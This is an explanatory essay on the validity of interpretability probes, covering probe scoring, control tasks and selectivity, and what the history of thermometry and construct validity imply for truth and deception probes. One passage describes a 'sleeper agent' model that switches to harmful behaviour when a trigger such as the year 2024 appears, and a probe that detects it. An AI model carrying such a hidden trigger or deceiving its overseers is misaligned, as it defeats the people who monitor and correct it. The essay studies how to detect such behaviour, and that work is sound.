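# How the validity of interpretability probes depends on the theory of the states they read

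## What a probe is and what its score shows

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that predicts a named property from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers train the probe after the network is finished and leave the network unchanged. The earliest probes for language, in about 2015, predicted grammatical properties such as tense or part of speech. More recent probes predict more ambitious properties, such as whether a sentence is true, how old the user is, or whether a model is about to act on a hidden instruction. Much of the interest in probes comes from AI safety. A language model can write that it is being honest, but someone who has only its text cannot check that claim, and a probe seems to offer a second source of evidence.

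Anyone with the data can recompute a probe's score. The probe's name, such as "truth probe" or "deception detector", is a claim about what the network contains. That claim depends on a theory of what a state such as belief or deception is, what causes it and what it does. People often take a high score as proof that the name is right, so it matters what produces a high score.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

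A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. The model first assigns each token a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then computes a new list for every token, called an activation, from the lists that the layer below produced. An activation often has several thousand numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

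In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as two additions. If h₍ₗ₋₁₎ is the activation that enters layer l, then, leaving out some rescaling,

h′ = h₍ₗ₋₁₎ + Attention(h₍ₗ₋₁₎)

hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part moves information between token positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network) works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. At layer 20, this total equals the embedding plus everything the twenty layers have added. A probe fitted there therefore has access to the word's identity (unless some layer has cancelled it), its grammar, the topic, and whatever the network has computed about the sentence, all summed into one list of numbers. Training a classifier to find truth in that sum does not guarantee which of these it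 will detect.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects sentences and gives each a label, the value of the property for that example. A person, a rule or another model may supply the labels. The researcher runs every sentence through the network, stores the activation h at a chosen layer and token, and fits a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

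The term w·h multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and the sigmoid maps it into the range from 0 to 1. The result, p, is the estimated probability of the label "true". Fitting the probe means searching for the w and b that minimize the average penalty on the training sentences. The penalty is −log p for a true sentence and −log(1 − p) for a false one, so a true sentence has a penalty of 0.13 if it gets p = 0.88 and 0.97 if it gets p = 0.38.

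A good fit on the training sentences proves little, because with 4,000 numbers per activation and only 500 examples, some choice of w will separate almost any labelling, even a random one. Researchers therefore score the probe on held-out data, meaning labelled examples they did not use to fit it.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The probe might score six held-out sentences as follows.

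| Held-out sentence | Label | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice is frozen water | true | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Madrid is in Spain | true | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Seven is larger than four | true | (0.5, 1.0) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Oslo is in Peru | false | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Iron is a gas | false | (0.0, 0.5) | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Two is larger than nine | false | (0.0, 1.5) | −2.0 | 0.12 |

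With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe gets four of six sentences right, an accuracy of 0.67. Another common score is the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Three true and three false sentences make nine pairs, and the true sentence has the higher p in eight of them (the exception pairs "Seven is larger than four" with "Oslo is in Peru"), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false sentences above true ones. Raising b to 0.25 increases every total by 0.75, which moves "Seven is larger than four" across the cut-off and raises accuracy to 0.83. The AUROC stays the same because the order has not changed. Since the AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, anyone using the probe as an alarm still has to choose one.

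Accuracy can also be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 90% of the sentences are true, a probe that always outputs "true" is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, and they worked out how much data a comparison between two probes needs before its result will repeat. They call a result that repeats reliable, and they distinguish this from validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. More data makes a probe's score more reliable, but it doesn't make a mislabeled probe valid.

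A high held-out score establishes decodability, meaning that a property can be predicted from activations, whether or not the network uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a case that shows how much less this is than the probe's name implies. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, switches it to harmful behaviour. They took a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded activations with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and used the difference between the two averages as their direction w. This direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

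The probe is an excellent alarm for that model, but its success is much weaker evidence that the direction stands for danger. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them, so a direction with a different label might have worked just as well.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Several years before safety researchers took up probes, linguists and computer scientists had the more basic worry that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates the problem with a classifier meant to detect the grammatical role of "walk". The classifier can memorise that "walk" goes with the tag "verb", so it needs only the identity of the word, and its high score doesn't show whether the network represents grammar.

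Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave the best-known early answer in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag out of 45, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and relabelled the whole text so that a word had the same tag in every context. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

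"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tests probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. An MLP probe, which can compute more because it has a hidden layer, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. It was only 0.1 points more accurate on real tags, but it predicted random tags almost as well as real ones. Dropout, the usual technique for restraining such probes, did not reliably increase selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units increased it to 16.6, with 97.2% accuracy on real tags.

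Selectivity also cast doubt on a comparison that researchers had considered settled. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second, at 97.2% to 96.6%, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But the linear probe on the second layer was more selective, with a selectivity of 31.4. This may be because the first layer is closer to the raw words, so a probe there can use word identity more easily. A probe on an untrained network stacked on ELMo's word vectors still reached 96.3%, only 0.3 points below the second layer, with a selectivity of 20.6. Earlier writers had compared probes to thermometers placed along a network, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

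Control tasks soon drew objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they do not resemble language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its random tag in a control task never changes, so the ideal probe for that task only memorises. It also argues that one should use the most powerful probe available if the aim is to estimate how much information about a property the activations contain. But activations can never contain more information about a property than the text they were computed from, so finding that the information is there shows little.

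*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measured the length of the shortest code that can transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The code is longer when extracting the property takes a more complicated probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a case in which control tasks seemed to give the wrong result. Its method, which uses a prompt to extract a property, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The suspected cause was the assumption behind every control task that only the probe can learn random labels.

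*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) sums up this debate and is still the usual reference for it. Belinkov thought claims about the absolute quality of a representation were hard to defend, and saw more hope in relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences.

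That limit matters for truth and deception, which are properties of sentences or whole conversations. Most sentences occur only once, so there is no vocabulary of repeated items that could be given random labels. Researchers have to base the control on some other structure that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position in the text. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Selectivity against this control, measured as a difference in AUROC, was positive for all 50 probes and averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

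A control works against a shortcut that someone has correctly guessed, but it offers little protection against one that nobody thought of. If the true sentences in a dataset happen to be shorter than the false ones, a probe that reads length will do well on the truth labels and badly on random labels, so it will appear highly selective.

### A floor and a ceiling for each score

Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that ends with a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Part of the review's advice was to set upper and lower bounds. A preprint of October 2026 turns that advice into a scale. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, starts from a target T that the probe should predict, a restricted set of information O (for instance, the surface wording of a sentence), and the full information I that the network receives. The scores are values of R², the share of the target's variance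 that a prediction accounts for:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

The floor is the best score that anyone could reach from the restricted information. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the probe's own score, R²_H, becomes a share of it:

U = (R²_H − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

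Garg uses accuracy instead of R² for yes-or-no properties. How much a raw score shows depends on the floor, which simple inputs already reach, and the ceiling, which is the most the full input allows. In an invented example with a floor of 0.55 and a ceiling of 0.95, a probe that scores 0.60 has recovered 0.05 of a possible 0.40, or 12.5%. If the floor is 0.20 and the ceiling 0.65, the same score means the probe has recovered 0.40 of a possible 0.45, or 89%.

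Both bounds can move when the data change. In one experiment, Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies into one estimate, a task for which the bounds can be calculated exactly. On a different kind of data, the probe's score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less to find. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, while the share of the range between them that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. When a truth or deception probe scores lower on unfamiliar conversations, the network's representation may have become worse or the conversations may contain less to find, and the raw score cannot distinguish between the two.

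Garg also fitted new probes to scGPT, an existing model of gene activity in single cells, and revisited several published probes for language models.

| Probe | Floor | Probe's score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT, one cell dataset | 0.60 | 0.81 | 57% |
| scGPT, another cell dataset | 0.13 | 0.57 | 52% |
| Truth, fitted on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
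| Age, gender and other attributes of a chatbot's user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | within the floor's margin of error |

For the language models, the floor is the score of a classifier that sees only short runs of characters and words. Within datasets of sentences like "seven is larger than four", this floor reaches 0.97 to 0.99 because the label follows from the wording, so the score of a truth probe fitted and tested on them is almost no evidence that it reads anything beyond the text. When the two are fitted on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier falls to chance and the truth probe does not, which is much better evidence that the probe reads more than wording. The evidence from the probes for user attributes is weaker. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute, so the high scores neither establish nor rule out that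 the model represents its user.

The scale is new and comes from a single independent researcher. Its weakness is that the floor and ceiling have to be estimated. If the text classifier is too weak, the floor will be too low and the probe will look better than it is. Nobody can estimate the ceiling for the language-model probes in the table, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower the share.

A deeper difficulty is that researchers have to choose O, I and T. According to the preprint, the choice comes from the scientific question and has to be made before the scores are computed. Consider a probe for deception in conversations. A floor computed from the words treats deception as something beyond what the words reveal. On the view that deceiving consists largely in saying certain misleading things, that floor subtracts part of what the probe was supposed to measure. Where no single floor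 is obviously right, Garg recommends reporting a series of them, each with more information than the last. Readers can then see how much the result depends on the choice of floor, but they still have to make that choice.

High scores raise a similar problem for probes of belief. Suppose a network is mistaken about one sentence in ten. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would match labels for actual truth only 90% of the time, so a probe that scored 0.97 on those labels would have to be picking up something besides belief. Whether 0.97 is a good score or a sign of a problem depends on whether the target is truth or belief, and the labels, which may themselves depend on a theory, do not determine which it is.

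### What a linear probe assumes

A linear probe also makes an assumption about how networks store states. The quantity w·h + b changes only as the activation h moves along the direction w, so the probe can find a state only if a flat boundary separates the activations that have it from those that lack it. Barez and colleagues report that networks sometimes encode concepts as directions and sometimes as curved, low-dimensional surfaces, and they decline to commit to either as the general rule.

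Linear probes are still a reasonable place to start, because they have little capacity to compute the property on their own, as the ELMo results suggest. The network's layers also begin by multiplying the residual stream by fixed matrices, so later layers can read in a single step whatever a linear probe can read. But very flexible probes risk finding structure that the network lacks. Barez and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen causal model.

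The board game Othello provides the clearest example of this assumption. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network on sequences of moves and tested whether its activations represent the board. A linear probe that classifies each square as black, white or empty scores 0.74. This is below the floor of 0.80 that Garg obtains from knowing only who placed each disc, not which discs have since been flipped. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe scores 0.99 and recovers 92% of the headroom.

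Both cases use the same network and the same games. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's turn. When a network stores ownership and turn as two separate directions, no flat boundary can separate black discs from white ones. A researcher who had probed only for colour might therefore have concluded that the network has no linear representation of the board. A nonlinear probe can compute colour from ownership and turn, so a researcher who relied on its success would have credited the network with a variable that the probe had computed.

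The rules of Othello determine the state of the board, so anyone can check a probe's labels by replaying the moves. Belief and deception have no comparable rules, yet the method requires the researcher to start from the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this style of research as proposing concepts that the network might use and then looking for components that appear to correspond to them. A good score, even one well above a sensible baseline, shows that activations vary with the labels, but it does not settle when the probe's output can be called a reading of belief or deception.

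## How measuring instruments depend on theory

Physicists and psychologists had to decide when an instrument's output counts as a measurement long before interpretability probes existed. The logical positivists, an influential school of philosophers in the first half of the twentieth century, thought that observation could be separated from theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes their view, anyone can read a mercury thermometer's scale without holding a theory of heat, and such readings then confirm or refute the theory.

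In 1906, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that nobody can adjust an instrument or interpret a reading without theory. On his account, a physicist has in mind both the real apparatus on the bench and an idealised version of it, and reasons only about the idealised version. In an idealised thermometer, for example, the tube is perfectly even and the liquid expands by a known law. A physiologist using a thermometer relies on the same theory but trusts that the physicists got it right.

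Duhem saw nothing wrong with relying on accepted theory for a practical purpose, such as measuring a battery's voltage to light a bulb. Testing a theory is harder, because a prediction follows from the hypothesis together with everything else the experimenter assumes. A failed prediction therefore shows only that at least one of these is wrong. Otto Wiener's experiment on polarised light seemed to refute Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which the light vibrates, because the dark and bright bands that Wiener derived from the claim did not appear. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration, and Henri Poincaré pointed out that Neumann's claim survives if intensity depends on potential energy instead. Similarly, when a deception probe gives a low score to a deceptive answer, the fault may lie in the probe, the labels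 or the theory of deception.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the philosopher Eran Tal distinguishes an instrument's indication from the measurement outcome. An indication is a property of the instrument at the end of the process, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a questionnaire. An outcome is a claim about the object, for example that its mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. Theory comes in when the experimenter infers the outcome from the indication, which requires a model of the whole process, including the object, the instrument and their surroundings. A surveyor who measures a length with a metal rod on a warm day has to use a theory of expansion to correct for the rod's change in length. Two people with the same indications and different models can reach different outcomes.

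A probe's indication is p, the number its sigmoid outputs. An outcome is a claim such as "The model believes this sentence." Inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about the instrument or the thing measured, and fitting the probe doesn't supply them. Philosophers of measurement call this reliance on assumptions theory-dependence. Most no longer regard it as a defect in itself, because without some assumptions about a quantity nobody could tell what an indication is evidence for.

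### The coordination problem

Some of those assumptions seem impossible to check. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the standard account of the difficulty in his 2004 book on the history of the thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives his argument in four steps:

1. A researcher wants to measure a quantity X.
2. Nobody can observe X directly, so the researcher infers it from something observable, Y.
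3. The inference needs a law that links them, X = f(Y).
4. To find f by experiment, the researcher would need values of X as well as values of Y, and the instrument was supposed to supply the values of X.

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement (from the Greek for "law"), and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls it the problem of coordination. In a thermometer, X is temperature and Y is the height of a column of liquid. In a belief probe, X is whether the network believes a sentence, Y is the activation and f is the fitted classifier. The labels supply values of X, but they don't solve the problem, because someone had to judge X to write them.

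The choice of f matters in practice. Suppose one thermometer contains mercury, another alcohol and a third water. Their maker marks 0 on each in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then divides the space between the marks into equal degrees. All three are then placed in one vessel, and as it warms up they read as follows.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
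| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Someone who assumes that the mercury in a thermometer expands evenly with temperature will conclude that alcohol expands unevenly, and someone who assumes that alcohol expands evenly will conclude the opposite. They can't settle the disagreement by looking up the true temperature.

One response is to give up the idea of a single true temperature. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, traces this to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who proposed in 1927 to define each quantity by the operation that measures it. Length measured with a ruler and length measured with timed light pulses would then be different quantities. The proposal removes the coordination problem, but it makes every instrument's readings of its own quantity correct by definition. Ernst Mach held the milder view that there is no fact about which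 liquid expands more evenly until people agree on a standard. Tal objects that this neglects the experiments that led people to choose one standard over another.

Early experimenters tried to find the true temperature. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed measured amounts of hot and cold water of known temperatures and calculated how warm the mixture should be. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, an equal mixture of the hottest and coldest water should have been at 40.0. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was best. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton, who thought that water's capacity for heat changes when hot and cold water mix, argued that the true temperatures were higher than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who had a different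 theory of heat, argued that they were lower. Deciding between them would have required measuring how water's capacity for heat varies with temperature, which would have required a trustworthy thermometer.

Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to derive the answer instead. He assumed that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that a gas of density ρ, with an amount c of free caloric in each molecule, has

pressure P = K₁ρ²c² and temperature T = K₂ρc²,

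where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing one by the other gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. At constant pressure, a gas's volume (which is inversely proportional to ρ) is then proportional to its temperature, and an air thermometer gives true readings. The algebra is sound, but the thermometer is only as trustworthy as the theory of caloric, which physicists later abandoned.

### Regnault's comparability test

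In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers in a way that needed hardly any theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other, a requirement Chang calls comparability. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass and found that their readings diverged as the temperature rose.

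| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees up to about 340°C. But a thermometer filled with sulfuric acid gas read almost 3 degrees below an air thermometer at 320°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

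The test makes one assumption, that a real property has only one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value and concedes that neither logic nor experience can prove it. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) treats comparability as a minimal condition for calling something a measurable quantity, because without it the same situation would have several incompatible temperatures, depending on the instrument.

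Regnault's apparatus contained mercury thermometers, which he used to estimate the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this use of instruments Regnault had just discredited, partly because the tubes held little air and mercury's errors there were small. He also points out that the test compares only the final readings. These could have disagreed no matter how Regnault arrived at them, and for mercury thermometers they did.

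But a type of thermometer can pass the test and still be wrong. If air expands unevenly as it warms, all air thermometers will be wrong in the same way, so they will still agree. As the NYU notes point out, Regnault never established that air expands in proportion to temperature. He was also lucky that the test gave a clear result, since several types might have passed but disagreed with each other, or none might have passed. Comparability is close to what Zhu and colleagues call reliability in a probe's score, and an instrument can have it without measuring what its maker thinks it measures.

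### Mutual correction of theory and instrument

Chang argues that people can solve the coordination problem in stages. They began by judging hot and cold with their skin. They noticed that fluids swell when things feel hotter, and built thermoscopes, devices that show whether one thing is warmer than another but have no numbered scale. People first trusted thermoscopes because they roughly agreed with sensation, but soon used them to correct sensation. For example, a cave feels cooler in summer than in winter, but a thermoscope shows that it is warmer. People then used numbered thermometers to correct thermoscopes. More stable readings allowed stricter tests of theories of heat, and better theories led to better thermometers.

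Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage starts from the imperfect one before it and uses the results to correct it. The questions "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring it?" can't be answered separately, but people can improve their answers to both together.

Sometimes almost the only evidence for a method of measurement was that it agreed with other methods. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics objected that he had no evidence that clay shrinks in proportion to temperature. Their alternatives, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, also depended on unproven laws. Chang concludes that the critics' standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

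Van Fraassen also defends this approach, which philosophers call coherentism because it justifies a claim by how well it fits with other claims and practices. He puts two conditions on a measurement. A physical interaction must leave the instrument in some final state, and a background theory must specify the object's possible states, so that the instrument's final state narrows down which of these the object could be in. In later work he adds a criterion for the quantity itself, which he calls empirical grounding. It must be possible to measure the quantity under some conditions, and different procedures must agree on its value, though the procedures may use connections that are part of the theory itself. Classical length fails this test if the speed of light is the same for everyone, because observers moving relative to each other get different lengths for the same rod when they use standard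 rods and clocks correctly. By this criterion, if three belief probes were each valid according to the same theory but disagreed about the same sentence, their disagreement would count against the theory's notion of belief as well as against the probes.

### Whether agreement secures truth

Measurements can agree because they share a bias, so agreement doesn't guarantee that they are true. Chang accepts this and concludes that we should not understand scientific progress as getting closer to the truth.

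In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2019) accepts the history but thinks this conclusion gives up too much. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard quantity of a substance. Jean Perrin obtained it from the jittering of small particles in a fluid, and Robert Millikan from the charge on drops of oil. The jittering that Perrin used as evidence was only noise to Millikan. Other physicists got similar values from the radiation of hot bodies and from the blue of the sky. None of these methods required assuming the value, so Isaac argues that their agreement is evidence of something fixed in the world. He does not claim that it proves matter consists of particles, because every method relied on that assumption.

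He makes a similar argument about precision. Early measurements of the constant had two or three significant figures, Millikan's had four by 1911, and by 2014 physicists had more than nine. Redefining terms cannot produce such precision, because the distances between numbers are fixed in advance and repeated results come closer together only if the thing measured is stable.

Isaac does not extend this argument to procedures that only sort things into categories. If guinea pigs don't fit zoologists' idea of a rodent, zoologists can redraw the category to include or exclude them. Many probe labels are categories of this kind. When a probe's output doesn't match an answer's label, a researcher can often remove the mismatch by changing what counts as "deceptive". Nobody could have made Regnault's mercury thermometers agree by redefining a word. The probe's output p is a number, but nobody has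 established that moving from 0.6 to 0.7 represents the same change in belief as moving from 0.8 to 0.9.

### The experimenters' regress and independent instruments

Scientists sometimes have to judge a new instrument before anyone knows what it should find. The sociologist Harry Collins studied one such dispute in *Changing Order* (1985). Joseph Weber had reported around 1970 that large aluminium bars were detecting gravitational waves, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. To know whether a detector was good, physicists had to know whether it gave the right result, but they needed a good detector to learn whether waves of that strength were reaching the earth. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress and argued that scientists broke it through social negotiation because the evidence could not settle the dispute.

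Experimenters usually address this problem by calibration, testing the instrument on a signal they already know. Weber's critics sent artificial pulses of energy into the bars and detected them better with their own method of analysis than with Weber's. Collins objected that this test assumes the pulses resemble gravitational waves, which was one of the points in dispute.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that Weber's critics had done more than calibrate. If Weber's analysis was worse for artificial pulses but better for real waves, running the critics' data through it should have revealed the waves. The critics ran it and found none. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals in recordings from two laboratories that, because of a time-zone mix-up, were actually made about four hours apart. An analysis that finds coincidences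 between events hours apart is faulty whether or not gravitational waves exist. Franklin's examples show that scientists can find faults in an instrument without first agreeing on the answer. They don't show that calibration is always trustworthy, and Collins is right that a stand-in signal has to resemble the real one.

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking gave two other reasons to trust what a microscope shows. The first is that different kinds of microscope can agree. Biologists using an electron microscope saw small dense bodies in blood platelets and wondered whether the instrument had produced them. They looked at the same platelets with a fluorescence microscope and saw the same pattern in the same places. One instrument passes electrons through the sample and the other makes parts of it glow, and Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if two such different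 processes produced the same false image. The second is that a microscope can be tested on an object whose structure is known because people made it. Technicians draw a grid of labelled squares, shrink it until it is invisible and make it in metal, and the microscope then shows the labels they drew.

Both microscopes still depend on theory. In *Science and Objectivity* (1989), Peter Kosso argued that theory-dependent evidence can test a claim if the theories supporting the evidence don't depend on that claim. A mistake about platelets, for example, would not make the optics wrong. By this standard, evidence about a probe is independent if its reliability does not rest on the assumptions behind the probe's labels. Two probes fitted to the same labels with different algorithms are mathematically independent, but both rely on the theory of the state used to produce the labels.

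### Construct validity

Psychologists face a version of the coordination problem whenever they write an anxiety questionnaire or a reasoning test. They call the theoretical attribute a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures its intended construct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the main accounts of what construct validity requires and applies them to language models.

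Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of lawful relations, which they called a nomological network. In a widely used theory of human abilities, reasoning consists of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and correlates with working memory and processing speed. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores show the relations the theory predicts. Psychologists have developed this idea into systematic checks, such as Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, which compares several traits measured by several methods.

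Denny Borsboom rejected this account. He holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this view, correlations are at most evidence of validity. He also thinks that few psychological terms, if any, have a network detailed enough to pick out one attribute.

Borsboom's account of validity can differ from Cronbach and Meehl's on when an instrument is invalid. Suppose a clock drives the hand of a "thermometer", and for a month the weather warms steadily from dawn until noon. Every morning the readings correlate with melting ice, open windows and people taking off their coats, as a theory of temperature predicts. A psychologist who had only those correlations would call the instrument valid. On Borsboom's account it is invalid even while the correlations hold, because heat does not move the hand. Cronbach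 and Meehl would also reject it, but only after someone tested a relation that it fails, for example by putting it in an oven.

Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute instead of behaving in ways that resemble reasoning. He acknowledges that interpretability research could find such attributes inside a network, but thinks the results so far mostly concern narrow matters such as places or addition. This is a fair objection to a probe for "reasoning" or "deception" whose only support is a high score, but it applies to the present evidence, and better evidence could still establish an internal cause.

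His own proposal also has a drawback. To keep the ordinary meaning of words like "reasoning", he would start from the network of relations that psychologists have established among people's abilities, and he admits that a language model's abilities may not be related in the same way. If a probe's scores then fail to show the expected correlations, Duhem's problem arises again, because the fault may lie in the probe or in applying the human network to the model.

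Borsboom's account also needs a theory. Showing that changes in an internal state cause changes in a probe's output doesn't establish that the state is a belief, which requires some account of belief. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova complains that psychologists who measure happiness often rely on what respondents ordinarily think happiness is instead of developing a theory of it. She thinks construct validation is sound in principle but becomes a technical exercise without a theory of the construct.

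### Calibration in consciousness science

Scientists who study consciousness have less to start from than early experimenters on temperature, who could more or less agree on freezing and boiling water as reference points. A typical consciousness experiment flashes a picture so briefly that people only sometimes see it. Participants then rate their experience, often on the Perceptual Awareness Scale, whose four steps are "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear experience" and "clear experience".

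Suppose someone reports no experience of a picture yet guesses it correctly more often than chance. The person may have perceived it unconsciously, or may have had a faint experience and been reluctant to count it as one. The ratings alone don't distinguish between these interpretations, and no instrument shows directly which is right. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* (2019), the philosopher Matthias Michel argued that the scale faces a coordination problem and that researchers who ignore it may systematically misinterpret their results.

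Brain measures don't provide an independent standard either. Researchers usually find candidate brain signals by comparing trials where people report seeing something with trials where they don't, so any errors in the reports carry over to the signals. To correct the reports using these signals, researchers need a reason to think the signals track experience more closely than the reports they were derived from.

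In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel rejected some sceptics' conclusion that nobody can calibrate such procedures. The history of thermometry supports him to the extent that it shows calibration can begin without a perfect standard. Researchers can start from cases that almost nobody disputes, such as a bright picture shown for several seconds and a blank screen, and use them to find conditions under which several measures agree. But a measure that works for these cases may fail for the faint glimpses about which theories of consciousness disagree, just as Regnault's mercury thermometers agreed at 100°C but gave different readings at 350°C. Tal doubts more generally that psychological measures will stabilise as physical ones did, partly because ethical judgements affect what counts as a good measure of something like quality of life.

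### How much a test depends on its own conclusion

Theory-dependence does different amounts of damage in these cases, depending on how the assumptions are related to the claim under test.

An instrument's dependence on theory is mildest when the theory is not the one under test. Franklin and colleagues discuss an experimenter who uses a mercury thermometer to find out whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands, but the experimenter can avoid circularity by calibrating it against a gas thermometer. The gas thermometer measures the pressure of a gas held at constant volume, so its readings don't depend on the law of expansion. Likewise, a researcher who uses an atlas to label sentences about capital cities relies on geography, but not on any claim about what a network represents.

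A circular test assumes part of what it is meant to support, but it can still fail. Regnault assumed that temperature has a single value and used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus, but his air thermometers could still have disagreed with one another. Similarly, a researcher might assume that a model believes simple facts, fit a probe to them, and use the same assumption to predict how the probe will score when the model answers harder questions. If the prediction is false, the researcher will know that at least one assumption is wrong but, because of Duhem's problem, won't know which.

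In other tests the circularity guarantees success. If "belief" means whatever the probe detects, no result can show that the probe fails to detect belief, which is Bridgman's difficulty. The same thing can happen less openly when a researcher revises the labels. The two-number truth probe described earlier got four of six held-out sentences right. If the researcher decides from the probe's own scores that the network must be mistaken about "Oslo is in Peru" and "Seven is larger than four", and drops both sentences, accuracy rises to 100%. Dropping every sentence a probe got wrong would give the same result for any probe that got at least one right.

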